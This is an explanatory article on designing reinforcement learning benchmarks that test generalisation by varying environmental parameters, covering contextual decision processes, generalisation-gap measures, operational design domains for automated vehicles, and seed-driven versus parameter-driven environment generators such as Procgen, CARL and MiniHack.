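# Designing benchmarks that scale in the number and range of environmental parameters, to test generalisation

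## Environments that vary, and what a generalisation score measures

A generalisation benchmark for reinforcement learning is a family of related environments. A learning program is trained in some of them and tested in others. The environments differ in features such as the friction of a floor, the colour of a background or the size of a maze. Each of these features is a parameter, and the values it can take are its range. A designer can make the benchmark more demanding by varying more parameters or widening their ranges, and a score is hard to interpret without knowing which the designer did.

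In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment one step at a time. At each step it receives an observation and chooses an action based on what it has observed. The rule it uses to choose is its policy, which is usually a trained neural network. The environment then produces a new observation and a number called the reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) defines the agent's goal as choosing the policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards. Interaction is usually divided into episodes, each running from a starting state to an end, such as one game or one attempt at a maze. The sum of rewards over an episode is the return, and the usual score is the average return over many episodes.

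### Why a training score is not enough

Classical work in reinforcement learning measured an agent's score in the same environment where it had learned. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) contrasts this with supervised learning, where researchers fit a model to labelled examples and routinely test it on separate ones.

A high score in the training environment can come from memory alone. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) demonstrated this with a deliberately crude program called the Brute, on Atari games in which the same actions always lead to the same outcome. The Brute stores the sequences of actions it has tried and follows the best one so far, occasionally taking a random action to look for a better one. In the game Asterix it averaged 6,909 points, against 3,501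 for DQN, a standard deep-learning agent, and it also outscored DQN in one of the other four games. The researchers then changed the games so that each step had a 0.25 probability of repeating the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. The Brute's average in Asterix fell to 308 points, while DQN's fell only to 3,123, and DQN now outscored the Brute in all five games.

Noise of this kind exposes an agent that replays a fixed list of moves, but it can miss other forms of memorising. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018), in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that adding randomness does not necessarily prevent or even detect overfitting, where a policy becomes tailored to the particular cases it learned from. Agents that all earned optimal rewards in training could still differ drastically at test time. In an extreme case, Zisselman and colleagues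 (2023), in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, trained a policy with memory on 128 mazes and showed it only its own position, hiding the walls and the goal. The policy memorised its routes through those mazes, and on new mazes its score never rose above that of the random policy it had started from.

The proposal to test on many environments is older than these results. In *Generalized Domains for Empirical Evaluations in Reinforcement Learning* (2009), Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues worried mainly that researchers tune methods to a handful of familiar problems. Their example was Mountain Car, a textbook exercise whose best policy is already known. An algorithm that uses this policy from the first episode, and never changes it, will beat every algorithm that has to learn. They proposed to replace the single problem with a generalised domain, which consists of a set Θ of problems, produced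 by a generator with adjustable parameters, and a probability distribution P over that set. The evaluator draws fresh problems from P for each run and averages the scores. If algorithms come close to the best possible score, the designer enlarges Θ. The 2008 RL Competition, which Whiteson and colleagues helped to organise, used domains of this kind.

A follow-up from 2011, *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning*, tried the idea on Mountain Car and two other classic tasks. For each environment, the generator chose a noise level between 0 and 0.5, a distortion of the observations and a rule for the starting state. The researchers tuned their methods on 25 sampled environments and tested them on 100 others. A method that estimated the scale of its inputs as it ran roughly matched one given the correct scale in advance, and clearly beat one with a single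 fixed scale. A single environment could not have shown this advantage, because a designer can find the scale beforehand and build it in. Whiteson and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the variation to favour the adaptive method, so the experiment is more useful as an illustration of the procedure than as evidence for the method.

They also distinguish fitting from overfitting. In their view, fitting an algorithm to the range of conditions it is meant for is always desirable, even if it fails elsewhere. Overfitting means fitting the evaluation at the expense of performance under those conditions. On this view, a benchmark has to state its intended conditions before anyone can say that an agent has overfitted. In their tests, the algorithm went on learning in each new environment, whereas later benchmarks usually freeze the policy before testing it.

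### The contextual Markov decision process

The standard mathematical model of a reinforcement learning problem is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action (the dynamics), a reward function and a distribution of starting states. *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) extends this model to a family of problems. Each context c in a set C has its own decision process M(c), and all the processes share the same states and actions. In one of the paper's examples, a diabetic patient's blood sugar changes from hour to hour in a way that depends on the patient's age and sex, which stay fixed during the measurement.

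Benchmark designers now often use a variant that Kirk and colleagues take from *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and Kumar, 2021). In this variant, the full state is a pair (s, c), where c is the context. An episode begins by drawing c from a distribution p(c), then drawing the starting state from p(s | c). The context then stays fixed, so the probability of moving from (s, c) to (s′, c′) is zero whenever c′ differs from c. The context can affect the problem in four ways. For a self-driving car, for example, the city sets the starting state, the road surface changes the dynamics, the weather and light alter the observations, and the destination determines the reward.

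A context may be a list of parameter values, such as friction 0.7 and gravity 0.9. It may also be a seed, a number that fixes all of a generator's random choices, so the generator always produces the same game level from it.

It also leaves open whether the agent can observe the context, which can determine whether the test is passable. In a minimal example from Biedenkapp (2026), *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning*, the context and the action are each 0 or 1, and the reward is 1 only when they differ. If nothing reveals the context, no policy can reliably choose the right action. So when the reward varies between contexts, the observations usually need to include some sign of the goal. Otherwise, a low score reflects an impossible task rather than a failure to generalise. Ghosh and colleagues show that even when the agent sees the whole current state, training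 on a limited number of contexts leaves it uncertain about which rules hold in a new one, which effectively turns a fully observed problem into a partly observed one.

Biedenkapp also objects to the assumption that contexts stay fixed during an episode. A robot that steps off a paved path onto grass encounters different friction mid-episode, and its own actions drain its battery. The objection seems right about robots, but fixed contexts are practical for a benchmark because each episode belongs to exactly one context, so the designer can relate every score to known parameter values.

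### The zero-shot test and the generalisation gap

To turn this model into a test, the designer chooses a training set C_train and a test set C_test from the contexts in C. The agent trains only on C_train. In a zero-shot test, it is then tested on C_test with no further training. The agent may use its memory of the current episode to adapt within that episode, but it carries nothing over to the next.

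Let R(π, C′) stand for the expected return of a policy π when the contexts come from a set C′, with p(c) rescaled so that the probabilities within C′ add up to one. The test score is then R(π, C_test), and the generalisation gap is

GenGap(π) = R(π, C_train) − R(π, C_test).

A large gap between training and test performance can appear even when the training and test contexts come from the same distribution. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a policy that maximises its return on a finite number of training contexts typically overfits to them.

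The gap has two known flaws. One is that a random policy scores about the same on both sets, so its gap is close to zero although it has learned nothing. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, therefore measured the score of random play on both sets of levels in several games from Procgen, a suite of games with generated levels. In the game heist, random actions scored 3.54 on the training levels and 3.15 on the held-out levels. After 25 million steps of training, the learned policies averaged 6.94 on the training levels and 3.00 on the held-out levels. Compared with random play, training produced no measurable benefit on the held-out levels, though the gap of 3.94 alone might suggest partial generalisation.

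A growing gap can mislead too. In the shooting game starpilot, Keshari found a gap of −0.23 after 8 million steps, which is indistinguishable from zero, and of 2.11 after 25 million. Someone who looked only at the gap would prefer the shorter run. But the average score on held-out levels was 18.35 after the shorter run and about 28 after the longer one. (The longer runs also used more copies of the game in parallel, so the length of training may not explain the whole improvement.)

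The other flaw appears when the test contexts are harder or easier than the training contexts. Suppose a perfect policy averages 10 points in training contexts but only 6 in test contexts, because the test mazes are larger and time runs out more often. Its gap would be 4, even though it had not failed to generalise. Easier test contexts would have the opposite effect, so a policy that does fail to generalise could have a gap of zero.

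One way to check for this is to train a second model directly on the test contexts and see how much better it does there. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) applied this comparison to language models. Models trained on the training questions by reinforcement learning did almost exactly as well on the test questions as models trained on the test questions themselves, while models trained to imitate worked examples fell well short. The paper concludes that the training and test questions probably resemble each other too closely for the split to measure much, so the reinforcement learning result is weak evidence of generalisation. If so, the designer needs to know how a test context differs from the training contexts, as well as that it is new.

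Kirk and colleagues recommend reporting test performance first, with the gap between training and test performance as a supplement. The gap can break a tie between two algorithms with similar test scores. It also matters to users who would accept lower average performance for more assurance that performance in use will stay close to performance in training.

### More parameters, wider ranges, more contexts

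When a designer can set k parameters separately, each context is a point in a k-dimensional space, C = C₁ × C₂ × … × C_k, where Cᵢ is the range of the i-th parameter. Letting another parameter vary adds a dimension, while widening a range extends the space along an existing dimension. Sampling more contexts only adds points within the same space.

In practice, the three can interfere with each other. A hundred training contexts on an even grid cover 100 values of one parameter, 10 values each of two parameters, or about two values each of six. Adding parameters without adding contexts therefore makes the training data sparser, and a fall in the test score could come from either the extra parameters or the sparser data.

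A large number of contexts does not guarantee a small generalisation gap either. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), who introduced the platform game CoinRun in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, also trained agents on random mazes between 3 and 25 cells wide. They varied only the number of training mazes, not the generator, and a sizeable gap remained even with 20,000 mazes.

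### Where the test contexts lie

The meaning of a test score also depends on where the test contexts lie relative to the training contexts. Kirk and colleagues illustrate this with two parameters, friction and the strength of gravity. In training, either parameter can vary between 0.5 and 1 while the other stays at 1, so the agent never experiences low friction and low gravity together. On a graph, the training contexts form two lines that meet at (1, 1).

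| Test context (friction, gravity) | Relation to training | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 1) and (1, 1) | Both values seen, and seen together | Interpolation |
| (0.5, 0.9) and (0.5, 0.5) | Both values seen, but never together | Combinatorial interpolation |
| (0.2, 0.5) | Friction outside its training range | Extrapolation in one parameter |
| (1.1, 1.5) | Both values outside their training ranges | Extrapolation in both parameters |

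Kirk and colleagues describe the middle category as the convex hull of the training set, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains every training context. Here the hull is a triangle in which friction and gravity add up to at least 1.5, so it contains neither (0.5, 0.9) nor (0.5, 0.5). Both points lie in the square of all pairs of values seen in training. Defining the category as this square therefore matches both the example and the idea of familiar values in an unfamiliar combination.

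On a level floor, an object's grip is proportional to friction times gravity. That product never falls below 0.5 in the training contexts, but it is 0.25 at (0.5, 0.5). A test can therefore count as combinatorial interpolation by its parameter values and still put the agent in more extreme physical conditions than any it met in training.

The label depends on the training set as much as on the test. If friction and gravity had varied independently during training, training would have covered the whole square, and (0.5, 0.5) would be ordinary interpolation. New contexts can also be close to old ones. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of an agent that trains with goals on the black squares of a chessboard and is tested with goals on the white squares. Every test goal is new but lies between goals the agent has learned to reach.

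Parameters without a natural order, such as a choice of colour scheme, have no intermediate values, so any value outside the training set counts as extrapolation. These distinctions are hard to draw if the designer can choose only a random seed, which is Kirk and colleagues' central criticism of purely seed-based benchmarks.

Where the parameters are explicit, researchers can score the regions separately. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) follows what has become a standard protocol. It samples 20 contexts for training, 20 for testing within the training ranges and 20 for testing outside them, runs ten episodes in each context and reports a separate average for each set.

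Kirk and colleagues also rank test protocols by difficulty. More training contexts make a protocol easier, provided the shape of the training set stays the same. More training steps also help, but often only up to a point, since they are unlikely to add much variety. A protocol becomes harder as more parameters take unseen values or unseen combinations at test time, and easier if those parameters had wide ranges during training. Interpolation along an ordered parameter is probably easiest, followed by new combinations involving an unordered parameter, then extrapolation along an ordered parameter, and finally extrapolation to new values of an unordered one.

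The ordering is only partial. For instance, it does not show whether two extrapolating parameters with many training contexts are harder than one with few. It is also based more on argument than on measurement, so a designer would benefit from checking it in their own environment. In the hardest cases, Kirk and colleagues see no reason to expect standard methods to produce a policy that acts correctly at entirely unseen values. They think success will require prior knowledge, built-in assumptions about how the environment varies, or adaptation during the test.

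## Choosing parameters and ranges from the conditions of use

A designer who wants to predict how a policy will perform in use has to take the parameters from the environment where it will work. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* argues for studying generalisation because such environments are dynamic, open-ended and always changing. In practice, conditions vary together, some change over time, and some are ones that nobody anticipated.

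### Cars, patients and robots

Rain makes the road slippery, darkens the sky, blurs a self-driving car's cameras and slows the surrounding traffic, all at the same time. A benchmark that varies only the grip of the road leaves out most of these effects, and one that varies each condition while holding the others at their normal values never tests them together. Moving to another city changes still more, including road layouts, signs and the habits of other drivers.

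A policy that sets insulin doses has to cope with patients who respond differently to the same dose. Even two patients of the same age and sex can need very different doses. Kidney function is one reason, because the kidneys remove part of the insulin from the blood. It tends to decline with age, so a generator of simulated patients that drew age and kidney function independently would produce too many old patients with the kidney function of young ones. Kidney function can also decline during treatment, so that a dose that was right at first becomes too high within months. Some patients also take a second drug that their records omit.

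Robots often learn in simulation, and no simulator matches reality exactly. *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues, 2019) sorts the differences by where they enter the control loop. The robot may start in a different position. A new camera changes its observations, a worn motor changes the force a command produces, and a heavier object changes the dynamics. The paper separates these lasting differences from noise, such as shifting wind, that varies from step to step. The amount of noise can also be a parameter.

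A designer can let conditions change during an episode and still give each episode one fixed, known context by making the schedule of changes part of that context. For the car, the parameters might be the minute at which rain starts and the grip of the road before and after.

### The operational design domain

Makers of automated vehicles already have to list the conditions their vehicles can handle. The industry calls this list the operational design domain (ODD). The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines it as the "operating conditions under which a given ADS is specifically designed to function", where ADS means automated driving system. The conditions can include weather, geography, time of day, and features of the road and traffic.

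The current international standard for writing an ODD, ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), requires a hierarchy of conditions. In a draft of the standard, ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2022), the hierarchy has three main branches. Scenery covers whatever does not move, such as junctions and the road surface. Environmental conditions include temperature, wind, rain, snow, airborne particles, light and data connections. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself. The format lets a manufacturer include a condition, exclude it or allow it with limits, for example by permitting rain only below a certain speed.

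The draft also calls for objective boundaries. "Heavy rain" is hard to test against, whereas a limit in millimetres per hour gives the designer a range. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) makes the same point about farm machinery, explaining that clear boundaries make it possible to measure how much of the domain a set of tests covers.

An ODD in this form is close to a benchmark's parameter space. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) treats the ODD as a product of six smaller spaces, one of which contains weather, lighting and road friction. Each point in the ODD is combined with one of 21 driving behaviours to produce a test scenario. The pass mark can vary with the conditions. For example, the car must keep a longer time to collision in poor visibility.

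The European regulation describes how to derive individual tests from the domain. The manufacturer lists the objects that the vehicle may meet, then what each can do, then how the vehicle should respond. A pedestrian may cross inside or outside a crosswalk, an animal may stand in the lane, and the car ahead may brake. The manufacturer then assigns numerical values to each event and justifies them with evidence such as recorded driving or accident data.

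For some events, the regulation sets the numbers. A vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid an unobstructed pedestrian crossing at up to 5 km/h, or a cyclist crossing at up to 15 km/h. But 5 km/h is a walking pace, and children run into roads, so a designer who used this figure as the top of a range would test the legal minimum and miss conditions that occur on streets. For critical scenarios, the European Commission advises manufacturers to cover reasonably foreseeable values, not only those already in their databases.

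### Building2Building

*Building2Building* (Taboga, Veilleux and colleagues, 2026) is an example of a complete benchmark suite built from conditions of use. An agent controls a building's heating, ventilation and air conditioning in EnergyPlus, an established building simulator. Most earlier suites of this kind had about 30 buildings or fewer.

The buildings come from two generators. One produces single-zone houses that reflect the statistics of Québec's housing stock. The other starts from reference designs for commercial buildings in ASHRAE 90.1, an American energy standard, and varies their size, window area, insulation and air leakage across 16 North American locations. The researchers generated 1,000 environments for each of six building types: houses, fast-food restaurants, warehouses, retail stores, small offices and medium offices. The agent controls two quantities in a house and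 36 in a medium office.

The commercial generator links its ranges to the climate. It uses Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each parameter's range into equal slices and draws once from each slice, so that even a small sample spreads across the whole range. Each draw starts as a number u between 0 and 1, which the generator then maps to a range for the building's climate zone. For the rate at which windows lose heat, the range runs from 0.8 to 1.3 times the maximum that the standard allows in that zone. With a linear mapping, the value is

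U = U_max(zone) × (0.8 + 0.5u).

The same u therefore produces a better-insulated window in a cold zone than in a warm one, and the benchmark avoids pairing a harsh winter with a building that nobody would build there. But these limits come from the 2022 edition of the standard, and many older buildings probably leak more heat than it allows. The range for the buildings' dimensions reflects the simulator more than real buildings. The researchers scaled the dimensions only between 0.7 and 1.5 because extreme sizes produced artefacts when the software chose the heating equipment.

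Four settings separate the kinds of change an agent may face:

| Setting | What changes between training and test | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Goal adaptation | Target temperatures and the penalty for using energy | Building and controls |
| Dynamics adaptation | Climate, size, and the walls and windows | Building type, controls and reward |
| Action-space transfer | The set of controls, for example from 5 to 10 or from 36 to 33 | Building and reward |
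| Cross-domain generalisation | Building type, and with it the observations and controls | Only what the building types have in common |

The last two do not fit the contextual model described earlier, in which every context shares the same states and actions. Taboga and colleagues make one policy usable in every building by describing each building as a graph of zones and equipment, and translating between the graph and the building's own sensors and controls.

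The reward at each time step is

r = −(1/Z) Σ (T_z − T*_z)² − w × E/τ.

Here Z is the number of zones, T_z is the temperature of a zone and T*_z is its target. E is the energy used per square metre, τ is the average that a standard controller uses in buildings of that type and climate, and w is the weight given to energy use. Dividing by τ was meant to give w a similar meaning in every building, but it only partly did so. At high values of w, the policies for small offices switched the system off, while temperatures in medium offices hardly changed. The predefined tasks therefore use only w = 0 and w = 0.5.

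The standard controller follows fixed rules like those common in real buildings. A policy's normalised score is its return divided by the controller's. Both returns are negative, so a score below 1 means the policy did better than the controller. For each building type, the researchers trained separate policies on eight test buildings with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. In houses with a constant target temperature and no energy penalty, the median score was 0.09 in one season, when PPO did better than the controller in all eight houses, and 3.23 in the other, when it did worse in all eight. In retail stores, PPO did better than the controller in at most one of the eight buildings for any task and season.

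Each of these policies ran in the building where it was trained, so the scores measure how hard the control problems are rather than how well the policies generalise. They do show how much one condition can matter, since a benchmark that covered a single season could have led to either conclusion about the houses. The comparison is also uneven, because the researchers tuned the controller on the test buildings themselves, for target temperatures that depend on occupancy and with no energy penalty.

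Two further experiments did test generalisation. In the first, policies trained on many houses were tested on 100 new ones and compared with specialist policies, each trained on one of those 100 houses. The specialists did best by a substantial margin. Among the general policies, those that also received facts such as floor area and year of construction did better. Both kinds of general policy kept most houses near the target temperature but failed in a few.

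Part of the specialists' advantage may come from repeated practice in one house. Each policy trained for 4 million time steps, and an episode lasted 25,920, so training covered only about 154 full episodes. A general policy therefore trained in at most about 160 houses, usually once each, while a specialist trained in the same house every episode. A generator that can supply thousands of contexts adds little variety if training is too short to use most of them.

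The second experiment trained a single policy on retail stores, restaurants, small offices and medium offices. The policy beat the standard controller in some of the 20 unseen test buildings. These were of the same types as the training buildings, so this was an easier test than the benchmark's predefined cross-domain settings, such as training on retail stores and testing on warehouses.

### From a list to a parameter space

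A designer starts by collecting candidate conditions. The European Commission distinguishes two sources: expert knowledge of what could go wrong and data on what has already happened. Using both covers more conditions, because experts can imagine hazards that have never occurred, and records include events that experts would not have thought of.

The next step is to classify each candidate by what it changes. For a driving benchmark, part of the result might look like this:

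| Parameter | What it changes | Source of the range | Varies with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap to the car ahead at the start | Starting state | Traffic recordings | Speed, type of road |
| Grip of the road | Dynamics | Brake tests on dry, wet and icy roads | Rain, temperature |
| Daylight | Observation | Light measurements over a year | Hour, season, cloud |
| Destination | Reward | Map of the service area | City |

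The classification helps explain a drop in score. If only the light has changed, the car should usually drive much as before, so a large drop suggests that the policy relied on irrelevant details of the image. If the grip has changed, the car has to drive differently, and the designer should check whether the policy could detect the change.

Ranges come from measurements where they exist and from physical limits where they do not. It is useful to record both. The measured range describes ordinary use, and the space between it and the physical limit is available for extrapolation tests. (Some training methods, such as automatic domain randomisation, widen the ranges as the agent improves, but the designer still has to decide which values the test will cover.)

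Correlations between parameters need the same care as ranges. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, distinguish dependencies that follow from physics from those that appear only in statistics. Their test case is a system that warns pilots of a possible collision. A large difference in height between two aircraft can shrink to nothing if a minute remains before they are closest, but not if only a few seconds remain. The designer can therefore calculate which combinations are harmless and remove them. Without such removal, 100 intervals for relative height, 32 for each aircraft's rate of climb and 60 for the time remaining already produce 6.1 million combinations. The full method removed about 60% of the space while keeping every combination relevant to safety.

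Statistical dependencies, such as the one between season and temperature, have to come from data. Because of them, the designer must also decide how often each combination should appear in the test. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, argues that tests should match the frequencies in use. His example is a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester with 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, and one with 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. At the actual ratio in Germany, about four cats to three dogs, the accuracy is 90.7%.

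Stefani and colleagues instead require at least one test in every remaining combination, however unlikely. This ensures that rare and dangerous conditions are tested, which a benchmark that matches the frequencies in use may miss, but it distorts the average score. A designer can cover rare conditions and still get a correct average by testing them more often than they occur and then weighting the results. If p(b) is the frequency of condition b in use and R(b) is the average score there, the expected score in use is Σ p(b)R(b). One test per combination is still little evidence, and Stefani and colleagues describe coverage as a prerequisite for correct behaviour, not a guarantee of it.

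### Screening parameters and holding some back

Every additional parameter makes the training data sparser, so designers look for parameters to drop or merge. Stefani and colleagues suggest combining the type and intensity of precipitation into one parameter, then checking that merging them doesn't hide dangerous cases. To find such parameters, designers usually run a sensitivity analysis, which measures how much the score changes when a parameter changes. The simplest version starts from normal conditions and changes one parameter at a time.

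Braking shows how this can go wrong. On a level road, a car at speed v needs a distance of v²/(2μg) to stop once the brakes are fully on, where μ is the friction coefficient and g is 9.8 m/s². Suppose the car starts braking 40 metres from an obstacle, and that normal conditions are 10 m/s on a dry road.

| Speed | Stopping distance, dry road (μ = 0.7) | Stopping distance, slippery road (μ = 0.3) |
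|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 7 m | 17 m |
| 20 m/s | 29 m | 68 m |

Changing only the friction or only the speed causes no collision, but changing both does. A screen that changes one parameter at a time would therefore discard both parameters.

A better screen varies all the parameters and calculates the total effect of each. For parameter i, this is

Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | all other parameters)] / Var(Y),

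where Y is the score. The numerator is the average variance that parameter i causes while the others stay constant. Let Y be 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, with the four cases in the table equally likely. The overall variance is then 3/16. Friction causes no variance at the lower speed and 1/4 at the higher one, an average of 1/8, so its total effect is 2/3. The standard interpretation assumes that parameters vary independently, so a designer should screen strongly correlated ones as a group.

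Even this calculation describes only one policy. If the car never exceeds 10 m/s, it stops in time on either surface, and friction appears harmless. A policy that doesn't use its camera will seem insensitive to light, and so may one that has already trained in every kind of light, although light could matter greatly to a policy without that training. It is safer to screen with several policies that differ in skill and training, and to drop a parameter only if it affects none of them. If there is a clear physical reason to expect an effect, the parameter probably belongs in the test even if the screen found none.

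The last step is to reserve some parameters for testing. The designer keeps them constant in training and varies them only in the test, which is easy in benchmarks such as LIBERO-Plus and KAGE-Bench that control named features separately. The test then shows roughly how well a policy copes with a kind of variation it has never met. It probably overestimates performance under unlisted conditions, because the designer thought of the reserved ones. Choosing the reserved parameters at random within each class, before seeing any results, prevents the designer from picking convenient ones. Once developers train on these parameters, they no longer test unfamiliar variation, so a long-lived benchmark needs new ones from time to time.

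### Conditions that nobody listed

Zhao and colleagues consider it generally impossible to predict and accurately model everything a robot may encounter in the real world. The same is true of roads, patients and buildings. Listing more parameters reduces the problem but does not eliminate it, so designers also test in the real setting.

European rules already require this for automated vehicles. Manufacturers may use simulation, but it cannot replace the required physical tests. The authorities also check the vehicle on a track and in real traffic, and they test it at the edge of its operational design domain, where the right response may be to stop safely. Similarly, a benchmark can include contexts outside the intended conditions and reward a policy that recognises them and stops.

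A draft United Nations regulation goes further in the same direction, requiring manufacturers to demonstrate safety through simulation, track tests and real-world trials (UN News, 2026). According to meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the draft relies less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its documented argument that the vehicle is safe (the safety case) and monitoring of vehicles in service. A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gives countries six months to object, and the regulation will fail only if more than a fifth do. Stefano Ammirati, an advocacy director at the international motoring federation, said in FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) that the true test would come from operational experience.

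The list of parameters needs revisiting when a vehicle is deployed in a new city. Under proposed UN guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a manufacturer may not need to change the ODD if the city's conditions fall within its existing bounds. But if the traffic laws or local driving behaviour differ from those the vehicle has been shown to handle, the manufacturer has to amend the safety case. Weather and road surface could match the old list exactly even though an unlisted parameter, such as how readily drivers give way, has changed.

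Real trials can miss rare conditions. If a policy completes 300 independent trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate under those conditions is below 1%. But a condition that arises once in a thousand trials has only about a 26% chance of appearing in those 300. Field results can also be hard to interpret. Taboga and colleagues cite a review of more than one hundred trials of advanced building control, which found inconsistent energy savings and limited reporting of costs.

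A failure in the field is most useful to the designer when the simulator can reproduce it. If some setting of the existing parameters makes the policy fail in the same way, the range was too narrow or the test missed that combination. If no setting does, the simulator may model something wrongly or lack a parameter, and the details of the failure are the best clue to what is wrong or missing.

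## Building the generator: random seeds, explicit parameters, or both

Once the designer has chosen the parameters and their ranges, a program called the generator turns them into environments. The main design decision is how much of each environment the experimenter controls. With a seed-driven generator, the experimenter supplies one number, the seed, and the program makes every other choice. With a parameter-driven generator, the experimenter sets named values, such as a friction of 0.7. With a hybrid, the experimenter sets some values by name and the seed determines the rest.

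| Design | What the experimenter sets | How to widen a range | How to add a parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-driven | A seed, and sometimes a difficulty level | Edit the generator's code | Edit the generator's code |
| Parameter-driven | Named values | Change the limits in the configuration | Expose another quantity in the simulator |
| Hybrid | Named values and a seed | Change the limits in the configuration | Add a named value, or take over a choice that the seed used to make |

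### The dispute over pure procedural generation

The best-known seed-driven benchmark is Procgen. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, built its 16 games so that the seed determines the layout, the artwork, and where and when objects appear. They gave the generator "maximal freedom", within basic design constraints, because an agent that faces so much variety has to learn a robust policy. Apart from the seed, the main control is a choice between an easy and a hard distribution of levels, and levels within each still vary greatly in difficulty.

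In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk and colleagues object that generating levels from seeds alone leaves the researcher with only one real choice, the number of training levels. Seeds have no useful order, so level 7 is no more like level 8 than it is like level 9,000. The researcher can train on one seed, on a small set, or on all seeds except a few, but cannot hold out the large mazes or the dark ones. Suppose an agent wins 90% of its training levels and 60% of new ones. New layouts, unfamiliar backgrounds or rare enemies could each explain the drop, and the researcher cannot tell which from the two scores.

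*CARL* (Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues, 2021) adds that such benchmarks mostly test how well an agent reads images. In Procgen's maze game, the agent must find the mouse, the cheese and the open squares in a picture before it can plan a route, so an agent that fails may have misread the picture or planned badly.

If a seed-driven generator records the values it draws, a researcher could train on seeds that produced small mazes and test on seeds that produced large ones. Kirk and colleagues accept that this is possible but expect it to take significant effort. It also becomes slow for rare combinations. If one level in a thousand is both large and dark, finding 100 such levels means generating about 100,000.

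They would keep procedural generation, which 21 of the 55 environments they reviewed use, because they consider it often the only good way to produce a large variety of layouts. They therefore recommend a hybrid that combines it with explicit parameters. Three of the survey's four authors also helped build MiniHack, one of its two examples of such a hybrid. The recommendation seems right for a benchmark meant to explain failures. Procgen is still adequate for testing whether an agent has learned more than its training levels, which is what its designers intended.

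A drawback of explicit control is that researchers can test their methods under slightly different settings, which makes their results impossible to compare. Benjamins and colleagues found this with CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. Several papers had varied the pole's length, each over its own range. A benchmark with many settings therefore needs a published standard configuration.

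### Explicit parameters: CARL and MDP Playground

CARL takes familiar tasks, including CartPole, a lunar lander and several simulated robots, and turns their physical constants into parameters. Its 16 environments have 131 parameters in total. About 98% of these change the dynamics and 5% change the reward, so CARL mainly tests whether a policy generalises to altered physics. This fills a gap, since only 19 of the environments in Kirk and colleagues' survey vary the dynamics.

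The experimenter widens a range in CARL by changing its limits. Adding a parameter is easy if the simulator already contains the quantity and hard if it does not. For example, gravity is a single number in any physics engine, but an experimenter can vary the wind only if the simulator models air.

The experimenter can also show the parameter values to the agent or hide them. Comparing the two conditions separates the ability to work out the physics from the ability to act well once it is known. Benjamins and colleagues found that agents that used the values learned faster and generalised better. This kind of information also helped the general policies in Building2Building.

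*MDP Playground* (Rajan, Borja Diaz and colleagues, 2019) uses sources of difficulty as its parameters. Researchers can delay the reward, add noise, include irrelevant information or require several correct steps in a row. Any parameter left out of the configuration is off by default, so researchers can study one difficulty alone. The environments are so small that training DQN for 20,000 steps took about 35 seconds on one laptop core, and a complete experiment with five reward delays and ten repetitions took about half an hour.

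In the version with discrete states, the agent earns a reward by passing through certain sequences of n states without repeats. With S states, of which T end the episode, the number of possible sequences is

(S − T)! / (S − T − n)!.

The experiments used eight states, two of which ended the episode. For n = 3, the other six give 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 possible sequences, and a reward density of 0.25 means 30 of them earn a reward.

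Independently adjustable parameters may still make a task hard in the same way. If the reward depends on a sequence of n steps and arrives d steps late, an agent needs its last n + d observations and actions to choose optimally. A sequence of three with a delay of one requires as much memory as a sequence of one with a delay of three. An agent with too little memory will fail at both, and a researcher who varied only one parameter could mistake the cause.

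### Hybrids: MiniHack, Obstacle Tower and Avalon

*MiniHack the Planet* (Samvelyan, Kirk and colleagues, 2021) bases its environments on the dungeon game NetHack. A designer describes a level in a short text file, fixing some parts and marking others as random. One sample file produces a small grid with two rivers, both of either lava, water or ice, along with trees on 5% of the floor, two random monsters and a staircase. The designer can widen a range by changing 5% to 20%, or add a parameter by adding a line. NetHack has more than 580 types of monster and 450 items, so the designer rarely has to program anything new. But the sample file doesn't check that the agent can reach the staircase, and a river of lava might block the way.

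Obstacle Tower began closer to the seed-driven design. In this 3D game (Juliani, Khalifa and colleagues, 2019, *Obstacle Tower*), an agent climbs a tower by finding keys, solving puzzles and avoiding hazards. At first, researchers could set only the seed and the starting floor. Version 2.0 also let them set the lighting, visual theme, floor layouts and room contents, according to *Obstacle Tower Challenge round 2 begins today*, an announcement by Unity, the game's maker. The change shows that a designer can convert a seed-driven generator to explicit parameters by moving choices out of the seed one at a time.

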